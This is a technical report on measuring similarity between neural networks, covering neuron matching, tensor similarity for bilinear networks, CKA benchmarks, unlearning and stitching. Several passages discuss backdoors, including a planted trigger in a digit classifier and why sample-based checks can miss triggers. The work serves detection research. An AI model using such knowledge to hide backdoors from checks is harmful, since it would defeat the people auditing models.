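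Tran and colleagues summarise the three methods in Git Re-Basin for pairing the neurons of two networks. Weight matching compares the weights of every possible pair of neurons and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Activation matching does the same with the neurons' activations, so it requires a probe set. The third method looks for the pairing that gives the lowest loss when the two networks' weights are interpolated. For a single layer, standard algorithms find the best pairing exactly. In a deep network, the pairings depend on one another because reordering one layer's neurons also rearranges the next layer's weights. Tran and colleagues note that Sinkhorn re-basin, a later method that optimises each layer independently, handles residual connections poorly.

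The invertible matrices M and N can change the weights inside each attention head, so reordering the heads doesn't remove all the symmetries. Tran and colleagues criticise an earlier matching method for transformers for overlooking this. The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O don't change with M or N, so it is enough to match the heads and compare these products, without aligning the weights inside each head. With rotary encoding, the first product becomes W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R is the rotation for a given distance between tokens, and one has to compare it at every distance.

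All of this assumes that each neuron has one counterpart in the other network. Suppose one network has an active neuron and an idle one whose weights are all zero, while the other has two copies of the active neuron, each with outgoing weights half as large. The two networks compute the same function, but the best one-to-one pairing gives a matrix similarity of only 0.71 for both the incoming and the outgoing weights.

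Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes a layer distance for ReLU networks of the same architecture that compares when neurons are active instead of what their weights are. It works as follows:

1. Rescale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate.
2. Run a sample of inputs through each network and record which inputs activate each neuron.
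3. For every pair of neurons, one from each network, calculate the Jaccard distance between their two sets of inputs. This is 1 minus the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. A neuron active on inputs 1 to 4 and another active on inputs 2 to 5 have three inputs in common out of five, so their distance is 0.4.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance and calculate the layer distance from it.

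For large samples, Kutomanov uses MinHash, a technique that condenses each set into a short signature from which one can estimate the Jaccard distance.

Reordering neurons or rescaling them by positive factors doesn't change these sets of inputs, so the method handles both symmetries of a ReLU layer. But the sets don't depend on a neuron's outgoing weights, and two neurons that are active on the same inputs can have opposite effects on the output. Using a sample also makes the comparison depend on inputs again, so the method can miss a backdoor if the sample lacks its trigger. One option Kutomanov discusses is to draw the sample at random from the input space, which makes the sample less dependent on a dataset but no more likely to include a particular trigger.

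### The tensor of a bilinear layer

Tensor similarity avoids matching neurons altogether. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace a network's weights with the coefficients of the polynomial it computes. This requires an architecture built entirely from additions and multiplications, and its basic component is the bilinear layer

y = D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)]

where L, R and D are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It is a SwiGLU layer without the smooth nonlinear function on the gate. Each output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs:

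yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, with Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ

The numbers Aₖᵢⱼ form a tensor with three indices, or a stack of square matrices, one for each output k. Each number is a sum over all the hidden neurons h, so reordering the neurons does not change the tensor. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, does not change it either. Rescaling a neuron's weights in L and compensating in D also leaves it unchanged. If the input includes an extra coordinate that always equals 1, the tensor can also hold linear and constant terms.

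One redundancy remains because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, so the output depends only on the sum Aₖᵢⱼ + Aₖⱼᵢ. Each matrix Aₖ is the sum of a symmetric part, (Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (Aₖ − Aₖᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output because its (i, j) and (j, i) entries are negatives of each other and cancel for every input.

For example, a layer can compute x₁x₂ by using L to read x₁ and R to read x₂, or the other way round. The first choice puts a 1 in row 1, column 2 of the matrix, and the second puts it in row 2, column 1. The cosine between these two matrices is 0. Symmetrising them (keeping only the symmetric part of each) gives the same matrix, with ½ in both positions.

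Tensor similarity is the cosine between the symmetrised tensors:

S(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩ · ⟨B, B⟩)

A symmetric tensor and its polynomial determine each other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine between two such tensors is 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other. A score of 1 therefore guarantees, as no activation similarity score does, that one layer's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every input.

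A calculation made for this report shows that the guarantee is much weaker for scores just below 1. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and one output, whose symmetric matrix A has norm 1 and a diagonal that sums to zero. Suppose the layer outputs 0 for inputs along some direction v of length 1. Let B be A plus 0.1 times the matrix vvᵀ. The score between A and B is 1/√1.01, or 0.995. On random inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, A's output typically has a size of about 1.4. But on an input of ordinary length that points along v, A outputs 0 and B outputs 100. A network could therefore respond very strongly to one pattern and still score 0.995 against a copy without that response.

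The weights can reveal the pattern, because v is the leading eigenvector of B − A. The 2025 paper *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* uses the same kind of spectral analysis on single networks, as Riggs (2026) describes in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*.

### Weighting by Gaussian inputs

The plain inner product gives every coefficient the same importance. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a version based on outputs, which they call the Gaussian metric. It is the average of A(x) · B(x), the dot product of the two networks' outputs, over inputs whose coordinates are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution. For a single bilinear layer without constant terms, the average is

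E[A(x) · B(x)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + Σₖ tr(Aₖ) · tr(Bₖ)

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the symmetrised matrices for output k and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Polynomials of higher degree have more terms of this kind. The formula needs only the weights, yet the resulting cosine is exactly what one would get by running both networks on infinitely many Gaussian inputs and comparing their outputs.

For a single layer, both versions give 1 in the same cases, but they can differ below 1. The functions x₁² and x₂² share no coefficients, so their plain score is 0. Their Gaussian score is 1/3, because x₁²x₂² averages 1 while x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ each average 3. In a post about the work, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state that the weight-space inner product equals expected agreement on Gaussian inputs. That holds exactly for the Gaussian metric but not for the plain version, which leaves out the diagonal terms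 that account for the whole difference in this example.

### Working through the layers

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a two-layer network with 256 inputs has a tensor of 256⁴ entries, or about 4.3 billion, for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid building this tensor by updating a much smaller table, G, one layer at a time. The entry in row i and column j of G is the inner product of the polynomials computed by coordinate i of network A's current layer and coordinate j of network B's.

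1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, since both networks receive the same inputs.
2. For the next layer, calculate four products: LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ, RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ, LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ and RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ.
3. Combine them into E = LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL. The second term allows for neurons that have L and R the other way round.
4. Replace G with D_A E D_Bᵀ and go on to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, add up the diagonal of G to get ⟨A, B⟩, up to a constant that cancels in the score.

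Running this computation for A with B, A with A, and B with B gives all the terms in the cosine and takes a few matrix products per layer. Changing the basis of the hidden vectors between layers doesn't affect the result, because the change cancels.

### The same function in different layers

The recursion symmetrises each layer separately. This removes less redundancy than symmetrising the whole tensor, which would average over every order of the input indices. A four-layer network has degree 16, so its tensor has 16 input indices, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use only the layerwise version because the full one is computationally intractable and would destroy the layered form that the recursion relies on.

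Networks A and B from the previous section show what the restriction costs. Both compute x₁²x₂², but A squares the coordinates first and B multiplies them first. The following calculation is this report's own. In layer 1, A's first coordinate is x₁², so both its L and its R read x₁. B's only coordinate is x₁x₂, so its L reads x₁ and its R reads x₂. The four products are

LL = 1, RR = 0, LR = 0, RL = 1

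and E = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. A's second coordinate, x₂², also gives 0. The whole table G is then zero after layer 1 and stays zero after layer 2, so the two networks have a score of 0 even though they compute the same function.

The score is zero because the two tensors store the same product under index orders that don't overlap. A's tensor has entries for 1122 and 2211, because A pairs each coordinate with itself. B's has entries for 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121. Averaging each tensor over all index orders would give both the same six entries and a score of 1.

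The Gaussian metric also gives 1. All three inner products are the average of x₁⁴x₂⁴, which is 3 × 3 = 9, and 9 / √(9 × 9) = 1. The previous section's perfect score for this pair therefore holds under the Gaussian metric and full symmetrisation, but not under the layerwise recursion.

Moving a computation to a different layer along the residual stream causes the same problem. In a bilinear network, a skip connection can be written as multiplication by the constant coordinate, 1. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in layer 1 and passes the result through layer 2, while another passes x₁ and x₂ through layer 1 and multiplies them in layer 2. The first groups its factors as (1 · 1)(x₁ · x₂) and the second as (1 · x₁)(1 · x₂), so the recursion again gives 0.

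Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that tensor similarity accounts for mechanisms that span several layers. This is true of the layerwise version in a limited sense. Its score includes interactions between layers and doesn't depend on the choice of hidden basis, but it changes when the layers group the same factors differently. So a low score doesn't show that the functions differ, though a score of 1 guarantees that they are equal up to a positive factor, since proportional tensors give proportional polynomials.

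The researchers ran one experiment with more than one layer, on a two-layer attention-only language model, but their description of it doesn't say which version of the metric they used. They say elsewhere that their experiments used algorithms like the layer-by-layer one, which suggests they used the layerwise version here. The results suggest it too. With the exact Gaussian metric, tensor similarity should have matched the similarity of the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs, which they also measured, but the two measures differed in what they showed about training. A difference in input scale or in the handling of the final normalisation could also explain this mismatch.

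### The choice of inputs that remains

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute tensor similarity "solely from the weights (i.e. no data)", but any inner product between polynomials still requires a choice about how much each input direction counts. Starting the recursion from the identity matrix counts every input coordinate equally and treats the coordinates as uncorrelated. The Gaussian metric makes the choice explicit by fixing an input distribution.

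This choice can greatly change the score. For example, the similarity between f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and g = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ is 0 with standard Gaussian inputs. It is 0.98 if x₃ and x₄ instead have a standard deviation of 1/3, and −0.98 if they have a standard deviation of 3. Neither function changes across these cases, and measuring x₃ and x₄ in different units could change the score just as much. Only a score of exactly 1 or −1 is sure to stay the same, provided every input direction still varies.

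The method does remove sampling error, along with the risk of missing a mechanism because no probe input activates it. This is partly due to the architecture. A ReLU neuron can output exactly zero over a whole region of inputs and become active outside it, but a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. A backdoor in a polynomial network must therefore have at least a slight effect on almost every input. Even a finite probe set can establish that two bilinear layers compute the same function. A quadratic polynomial in 1,024 variables has 525,825 coefficients, so two such layers that agree on that many inputs in general position agree on all inputs, ignoring rounding.

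The equivalence with Gaussian inputs also suggests a rough substitute for networks that aren't polynomials. One could feed random Gaussian vectors into two ordinary transformers in place of token vectors and compare their outputs. Weight symmetries and regrouping between layers would have no effect, because neither changes the outputs. However, this reintroduces sampling error, which can be large. For x₁²x₂², an estimate of the average squared output from 10,000 samples has a standard error of about 12%.

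Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts output similarity on non-Gaussian inputs. They trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers drawn from nine distributions, with five random starts for each distribution. They saved 14 checkpoints from every run and compared pairs by tensor similarity and by the cosine similarity of their outputs. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs.

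On the ninth distribution, where the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The researchers' explanation is that the last number is almost never the second-highest, so the network learns not to choose it and many weights stop affecting the result. Scale may also matter, because a fixed input of −10 multiplies some terms of the output by 10 and one by 100, while tensor similarity gives these terms no extra weight.

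The test is encouraging, but it covers only tiny single-layer networks, many of which never learned the task. A bilinear layer without constant terms gives the same output for x and −x, so accuracy levelled off at around 50% or lower on the six distributions that were symmetric about zero.

The input distribution matters more for language models. A commenter on the researchers' post objected that a disproportionate share of the measured difference between two models would come from their behavior on random strings. One of the researchers replied that showing such differences is "actually a feature (not a bug)", and that anyone who prefers real text can replace the standard metric with the covariance matrix of a dataset.

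Each position suits a different purpose. Ordinary text is a poor guide for someone looking for hidden behaviour, because they don't know which strings might trigger it. But responses to noise are of little use for finding out whether two models handle English in the same way. Using a dataset's covariance would help with that comparison, but the score would again depend on data, and it would capture only the correlations between pairs of input coordinates.

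Gaussian inputs are also less like text than random strings are. A language model receives each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which the embedding matrix turns into a dense vector. The product of two different coordinates of the same token is always zero, and squaring a coordinate doesn't change it. Two polynomials can therefore agree on every possible text and still have different coefficients. Tensor similarity applied to these token vectors could score two models below 1 even though their outputs match on every text.

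### The restriction to polynomial networks

The main limitation of tensor similarity is that it doesn't work on ordinary transformers. Softmax, GELU and the gate in SwiGLU aren't polynomials, so researchers can't use the method to compare existing Llama or Qwen models. They have to train a different kind of model first, which can use bilinear layers instead of MLPs and bilinear attention instead of softmax attention. Bilinear attention calculates two dot products for every pair of tokens, each with its own query and key, and multiplies them to get the attention weight.

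The appeal of such models depends partly on how well they perform, and the evidence is good for the MLP. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports that bilinear MLPs perform competitively. Riggs also cites Noam Shazeer's 2020 experiments on filling in missing spans of text, in which a bilinear layer did better than the original gated design with a sigmoid.

There is less evidence about attention. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, combining either a bilinear layer or SwiGLU with either softmax or bilinear attention. He then measured how much training each needed to reach the same loss. The choice between a bilinear layer and SwiGLU made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one, even though bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, which slightly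 favoured it. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

The bilinear versions did much worse in earlier runs at the size of the smallest GPT-2. Riggs suspects this was because other people had tuned the training code for softmax attention at that size. That is plausible, but the results still differ between the two sizes tested, and two sizes can't show how the gap would change in much larger models. Riggs doubts that developers would use the architecture for frontier models if it scaled much worse, say by 50%.

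Bilinear attention is also less expressive than softmax attention. A table of dot products between queries and keys with D coordinates has rank at most D, and multiplying two such tables entry by entry gives a rank of at most D², while softmax has no such limit. But the computation for bilinear attention can grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, so long texts would require less computation.

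The models in these performance tests weren't fully polynomial either. Riggs normalised the queries and keys, a step that falls outside the framework. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated tensor similarity on a language model without this step. It normalises only once, just before the final matrix, using a single number taken from the first token. It has two layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models Riggs trained.

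## Controlled experiments with known changes in function

Researchers can test whether similarity scores detect real changes by altering a network's function in a known way, for example by teaching it one more digit, and seeing which scores respond. A score fails if it stays high when the function has changed, or drops when the function hasn't.

If a similarity score stays high after a known change in function, that one case proves that a high score doesn't guarantee the same function. It gives little idea of how often such misses occur in large models, because researchers choose the changes and sometimes pick ones meant to be hard to detect. Estimating the rate would require a representative sample of the changes that ordinary training produces. The networks tested can also be small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran four experiments to test tensor similarity, all on networks with fewer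 than three million parameters.

### A backdoor in a digit classifier

In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a network that reads digits from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The network has a linear map to 128 dimensions, one bilinear layer with 256 neurons, and a linear map to ten outputs. After ordinary training, the researchers trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9.

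The backdoor worked on 96% of marked images. Accuracy on clean images remained at 85% in training and 81% in testing, so the usual performance figures did not show the change.

The researchers compared checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the backdoor, and summarised each score by

Δ = average similarity within the two groups − average similarity between them

For example, if checkpoints from the same group score 0.95 on average and checkpoints from different groups score 0.70, Δ is 0.25. A larger Δ means the score separates the two groups more sharply.

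| What the score compares | What the researcher must know | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | Nothing about the backdoor | 0.09 |
| Weights, by matrix similarity | Nothing about the backdoor | 0.15 |
| Weights, by tensor similarity | Nothing about the backdoor | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for digit 9 | The target digit | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | The trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on marked images give the strongest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. The figure for digit 9 also depends on knowing which digit to examine. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede in their post that choosing this digit in advance "would be cheating", though they argue that one could find it by tracing which outputs the change affects most. Digit 4 changed too, which they attribute to its resemblance to 9.

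Without inside knowledge, tensor similarity has a Δ of 0.24, and matrix similarity, which the post calls "not a bad baseline", has a Δ of 0.15. Matrix similarity has an advantage here because both groups of checkpoints come from the same training run, so their neurons are mostly still in the same order. The gap is also hard to interpret because Δ ignores how much the scores vary within each group. A Δ of 0.15 with little variation could separate the groups better than 0.24 with a lot. The researchers also report no Δ for a network trained equally long on clean images alone, which would show how much of the change came from the backdoor and how much from further training.

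The experiment's biggest gap is that it doesn't compare hidden activations. It shows that comparing outputs on clean images barely detects the backdoor, but linear CKA on the bilinear layer could have given a different result. The ten outputs depend on at most ten directions of that layer's 128-dimensional result, so further training could change the other 118 greatly without affecting any output. CKA might then have dropped on clean images. That drop would have shown that the network had changed, but not whether the change was a backdoor or a harmless rearrangement.

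Other researchers have studied backdoors by changing the inputs and comparing hidden activations. *Lie Detector* (2025) searches for a trigger that sets off a suspect model's hidden behaviour and makes its activations differ, as measured by CKA, from those of a second model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) starts from prompts known to contain the trigger and looks for features that are more or less active in the backdoored model than in a clean one. Activation comparisons can therefore help when the trigger is known or a search can find it.

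### Forgetting and relearning a digit

The second SVHN experiment used the same small architecture. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9 one at a time. After it had learned 9, the researchers continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the training data so that the network forgot it, and then put 9 back. Each stage lasted 20 passes through the data.

Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9 from those without it, especially in the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9. The network that had forgotten 9 resembled the networks that had never learned it, and its similarity to the networks that could recognize 9 was close to zero. Matrix similarity and CKA on the outputs showed a much weaker pattern.

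CKA on all ten outputs should show a weaker pattern even if it works perfectly. Suppose the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and training replaces one of them with something unrelated. Linear CKA over all ten is then 0.9, although the changed output alone would score 0. Part of the advantage of the digit-9 comparison therefore comes from looking at only one output. The researchers tried the same restriction with matrix similarity, which still showed the forgetting much less clearly, but they report no such comparison for outputs. They again left out hidden activations.

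In a variant of this experiment, the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. They subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one to represent what the network gained by learning 9. The similarity between this difference and the first network's tensor fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit. Comparing raw weights would be of little use here, because neurons in the two networks don't correspond.

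### Modular addition and a small language model

The third experiment followed a network with one bilinear layer of 64 neurons as it learned to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). The network got the training examples right almost immediately, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from chance to perfect only later, a delay known as grokking. Earlier work had found that networks solve this task with periodic functions at a few frequencies.

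Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three groups, corresponding to the random start, memorisation and the final solution. It kept changing after accuracy reached 100%, as the network was still settling on its frequencies. This is good evidence that the score follows a known reorganisation. However, the researchers report no other similarity score for this task, so the experiment can't show that activation similarity would have missed the change.

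Modular addition also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so comparing outputs on all of them would have measured functional similarity with no sampling error. Tensor similarity could be less accurate than this comparison. The network receives each number as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so about half the entries in the tensor never affect an answer, but they still count towards the score.

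The last experiment used the two-layer attention-only language model, with eight heads per layer and a width of 256. The researchers trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and saved 101 checkpoints. They compared the checkpoints using five scores: tensor similarity, matrix similarity, and the similarity of outputs on text, outputs on Gaussian inputs, and the residual stream just before the final matrix on text. This point in the residual stream is the only hidden site compared in any of the four experiments, and the outputs constrain it more directly than any other hidden site.

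Four of the scores separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity also divided the later checkpoints into groups, with sharp transitions between them. A measure of how well the model predicted common short sequences of tokens kept changing through most of training, so the model was still learning.

But the researchers write that they "didn't explore what those differences correspond to", so the experiment lacks the known change that makes the others informative. Tensor similarity may have detected real developments that the other scores missed, differences with no effect on text, or computation moving between layers.

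### Why outputs on Gaussian inputs might blur the changes

Outputs on Gaussian inputs should have shown the same groups of checkpoints as tensor similarity under the exact Gaussian metric, but they didn't. The paper doesn't explain why, though its methods suggest several possibilities.

The researchers probably used the layer-by-layer algorithm, which omits the Gaussian metric's diagonal terms. A simple example shows that the recursive calculation can be a poor approximation, although a footnote to the post describes it as "a very tight approximation".

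Suppose two layers each have 256 inputs and one output. They share a multiple of x₁² + … + x₂₅₆², which accounts for one eleventh of the squared norm of each tensor. The remaining parts of the two tensors are unrelated to each other, and each has a diagonal that sums to zero. The similarity is 1/11, or 0.09, without the extra terms and 0.93 with them. On a random Gaussian input, the sum of 256 squares is nearly always close to 256, so the shared part adds the same number to both outputs, and that number barely changes from one input to the next. If the language model's checkpoints shared a part like this, their outputs on Gaussian inputs would look alike even if most of their coefficients changed.

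Input scale could have a similar effect. The researchers describe their Gaussian inputs as "matched-σ", so the standard deviation may not have been 1. In this model, the residual stream carries the input forward directly, while each attention layer adds terms of degree five. Halving the standard deviation divides the squared size of the linear terms by 4 and that of the degree-five terms by 1,024. With small inputs, the outputs therefore mostly reflect the direct path and provide little information about attention.

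The final normalisation is another possible cause. It divides by a number that depends on the input, so it isn't a polynomial and the tensor formula has to leave it out, but the running model's outputs would normally include it.

Sampling error could also matter, because two attention layers give a polynomial of degree up to 25. For example, estimating the average squared output of x²⁵ requires averaging x⁵⁰. Half of that average comes from values of x above 7.1 or below −7.1, which occur about once in 800 billion draws. The problem is milder for a polynomial spread over many coordinates.

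Calculating the exact Gaussian metric for the same checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations. If the groups disappeared, the omitted terms would be the main cause; otherwise, the cause would have to be the scale, the normalisation or the sampling.

### Early tests of hidden-activation scores

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a score comparing hidden activations should respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore those that don't. They mostly used BERT, an early transformer language model, and compared Procrustes distance, linear CKA and PWCCA, a form of CCA that weights some correlations more than others.

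The first comparison used BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model, even the first or last. The effect of initialization outweighed the large differences between layers. CKA did better. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

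CKA did worse when Ding and colleagues deleted information from a layer's activations by removing principal components, starting with the smallest. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score more than training from a different random start did. The figures for BERT's last layer are below. The probe was 80% accurate on the full activations, and guessing would give 50%.

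| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues say that CKA doesn't detect changes outside the top ten principal components, but deleting 97% of the components in the last layer, which has 768 dimensions, leaves about 23. With either figure, CKA failed to detect a large loss of information. The deletion changed what could be decoded from the activations with a probe, but they didn't feed the reduced activations back into BERT to see how its own outputs changed.

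They then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples, of which 3,740 came from language models. For each group of networks or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether those with activations further from the reference's also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the language tests. A value of 1 means that activation distance and accuracy difference give the same ordering.

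| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | HANS, misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
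| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The HANS result is one of the best arguments for activation similarity. It comes from 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one part of HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it, as in "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". All three scores used activations from ordinary sentences only, yet they partly predicted which models would differ on the misleading ones.

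Activation similarity can thus reveal differences in behaviour on inputs outside the probe set, provided that whatever causes them also affects activations on the probe inputs. A backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger doesn't meet this condition. When the models also differed in pretraining, however, none of the scores did well, and many of the correlations for sentences with numbers weren't statistically significant. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one.

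### ReSi and later benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether models with more similar activations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of models known to differ in the share of random labels in their training data, their reliance on a misleading shortcut, or their exposure to altered inputs. The last checks whether layers further apart in one network get lower similarity scores.

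Across all the tests on language models, linear CKA ranked first, but it ranked eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. No measure was best everywhere. The researchers recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language.

CKA was the best overall measure for language, but it failed some of the tests. For BERT on film reviews, its correlation with similarity in accuracy was −0.06, so it did not help identify which models performed alike. The stricter test of function was whether models gave similar probabilities to individual reviews, and CKA predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.48.

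CKA also did poorly at separating BERT models that had learned to rely on a shortcut from those that had not. It scored 0.38, where 1 means perfect separation and random similarity values would score roughly the share of pairs that belong to the same group. Three nearest-neighbour measures each scored 0.64. For models trained with different proportions of random labels, CKA scored 0.59, while a measure that rotates one set of activations onto the other and averages the cosine similarities scored 0.99.

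Preprocessing also affected the results. Procrustes distance scored 0.86 on the random-label test with activations at their original size, but 0.49 with rescaled activations. The size of the activations evidently carried information about how the models had been trained, and linear CKA always ignores size.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that the tests based on training conditions are difficult to interpret, because models that behave identically can still work differently inside. A measure that separates such models would detect a real difference in their activations, but not in their function. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) proposes a benchmark with the same ambiguity. It tests whether measures group models by architecture and training method, which needn't match how the models behave.

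ReSi also compares only the last hidden layer. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing networks:

1. For each layer, they convert the table of similarities between inputs into probabilities for a random walk, in which a step is more likely between inputs that the layer represents as similar.
2. They multiply the tables for the chosen layers, so that each step of the walk uses a different layer.
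3. They calculate CKA between the products for the two networks.

This avoids having to decide which layers in the two networks correspond. In the ReSi tests on film reviews, it raised the correlation with similarity in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Its correlation with similarity in outputs was higher than ordinary CKA's on SmolLM2 (0.66 against 0.52) but lower on BERT (0.40 against 0.48).

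The method also improved on CKA in Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests, but the correlations were still low, at 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. Layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy and the deepest layers worked best for outputs, so someone using the method on a new problem would have to decide which layers to combine without knowing the answer. The product can include only a limited number of layers, because multiplying many of these tables gradually erases the differences between inputs.

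### Removing an ability on purpose

Machine unlearning provides another kind of known change. The aim is to make a trained model lose a particular ability or piece of knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares classifiers with such a retrained model. In the first three of the four layers tested, CKA was about 0.9 even for the original classifier, which had unlearned nothing. A high score in those layers is therefore no evidence that unlearning has worked, and the paper bases its main conclusions on the last layer before the classifier's output.

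The opposite problem appears in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026). Some models did well on the paper's tests of unlearning, but their activations were not necessarily closer than the original model's to those of the retrained model, which was the target. A researcher who judged them by CKA could therefore have wrongly concluded that unlearning had failed.

CKA can also miss a large change even when the probe set contains the relevant inputs. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained models that accept both text and images to stop complying with harmful requests in one form, and tested whether this carried over to the other. In five of six cases, lower CKA between a model's activations before and after training went with stronger carry-over, so the score was usually informative. The exception was LLaVA. After it was trained on text alone, the success rate of harmful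 requests that used images fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA on harmful images was still 0.95. The probe set held only 100 examples of each kind, though the paper used the debiased version of CKA. CKA may have missed the change because refusal depends on a direction with little variance, to which CKA gives little weight.

A high score after unlearning can nevertheless be useful, because it may show that an ability is still present. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) studied unlearning in Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, and distinguished forgetting that further training could reverse from permanent forgetting. CKA close to 1 between the original and altered models was a sign of reversible forgetting, while persistently low CKA was a sign of permanent damage. In the reversible cases, the model's answers had changed, but most of the internal structure behind the old answers remained.

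## Experiments that pass one network's activations to another

A similarity score compares activations that two networks have already produced. Stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and checks whether the combined network still works. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks and choose a layer in each. The first network supplies the activations and the second receives them.
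2. Fit a map from the first network's activations at its chosen layer to the second network's activations at its own. The map is usually affine, which means that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token.
3. Run the first network up to its chosen layer, apply the map, and run the remaining layers of the second network.
4. Compare the combined network's accuracy with the second network's own accuracy.

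If the second network classifies 90% of images correctly and the combined one 81%, the relative accuracy is 0.9.

Stitching tests whether the receiving layers can use the activations, which no geometric score does. If the first network lacks information that the receiving layers expect in a low-variance direction, linear CKA may hardly fall, but the combined network will make mistakes. Stitching is also less sensitive than linear CKA to uneven stretching of the activations, because the map can undo it. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) still connects the two by showing that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Such a bound limits the error when alignment is high, but low alignment doesn't mean that stitching must fail.

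### Two ways to fit the map

Task-loss matching adjusts the map until the combined network gives the correct labels. Direct matching makes the mapped activations as close as possible to those the second network computes for the same input, without using the labels. For an affine map, this is an ordinary least-squares problem.

This choice matters for networks A and B, which compute x₁²x₂² in different steps. A's last layer multiplies x₁² by x₂², while B's squares x₁x₂. If we pass B's middle activation, w = x₁x₂, to A's last layer, task-loss matching can find the map that turns w into (w, w). A's last layer then outputs w², which is correct for every input. But A's middle layer contains only squares, which are never negative, and half the numbers this map supplies are negative when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

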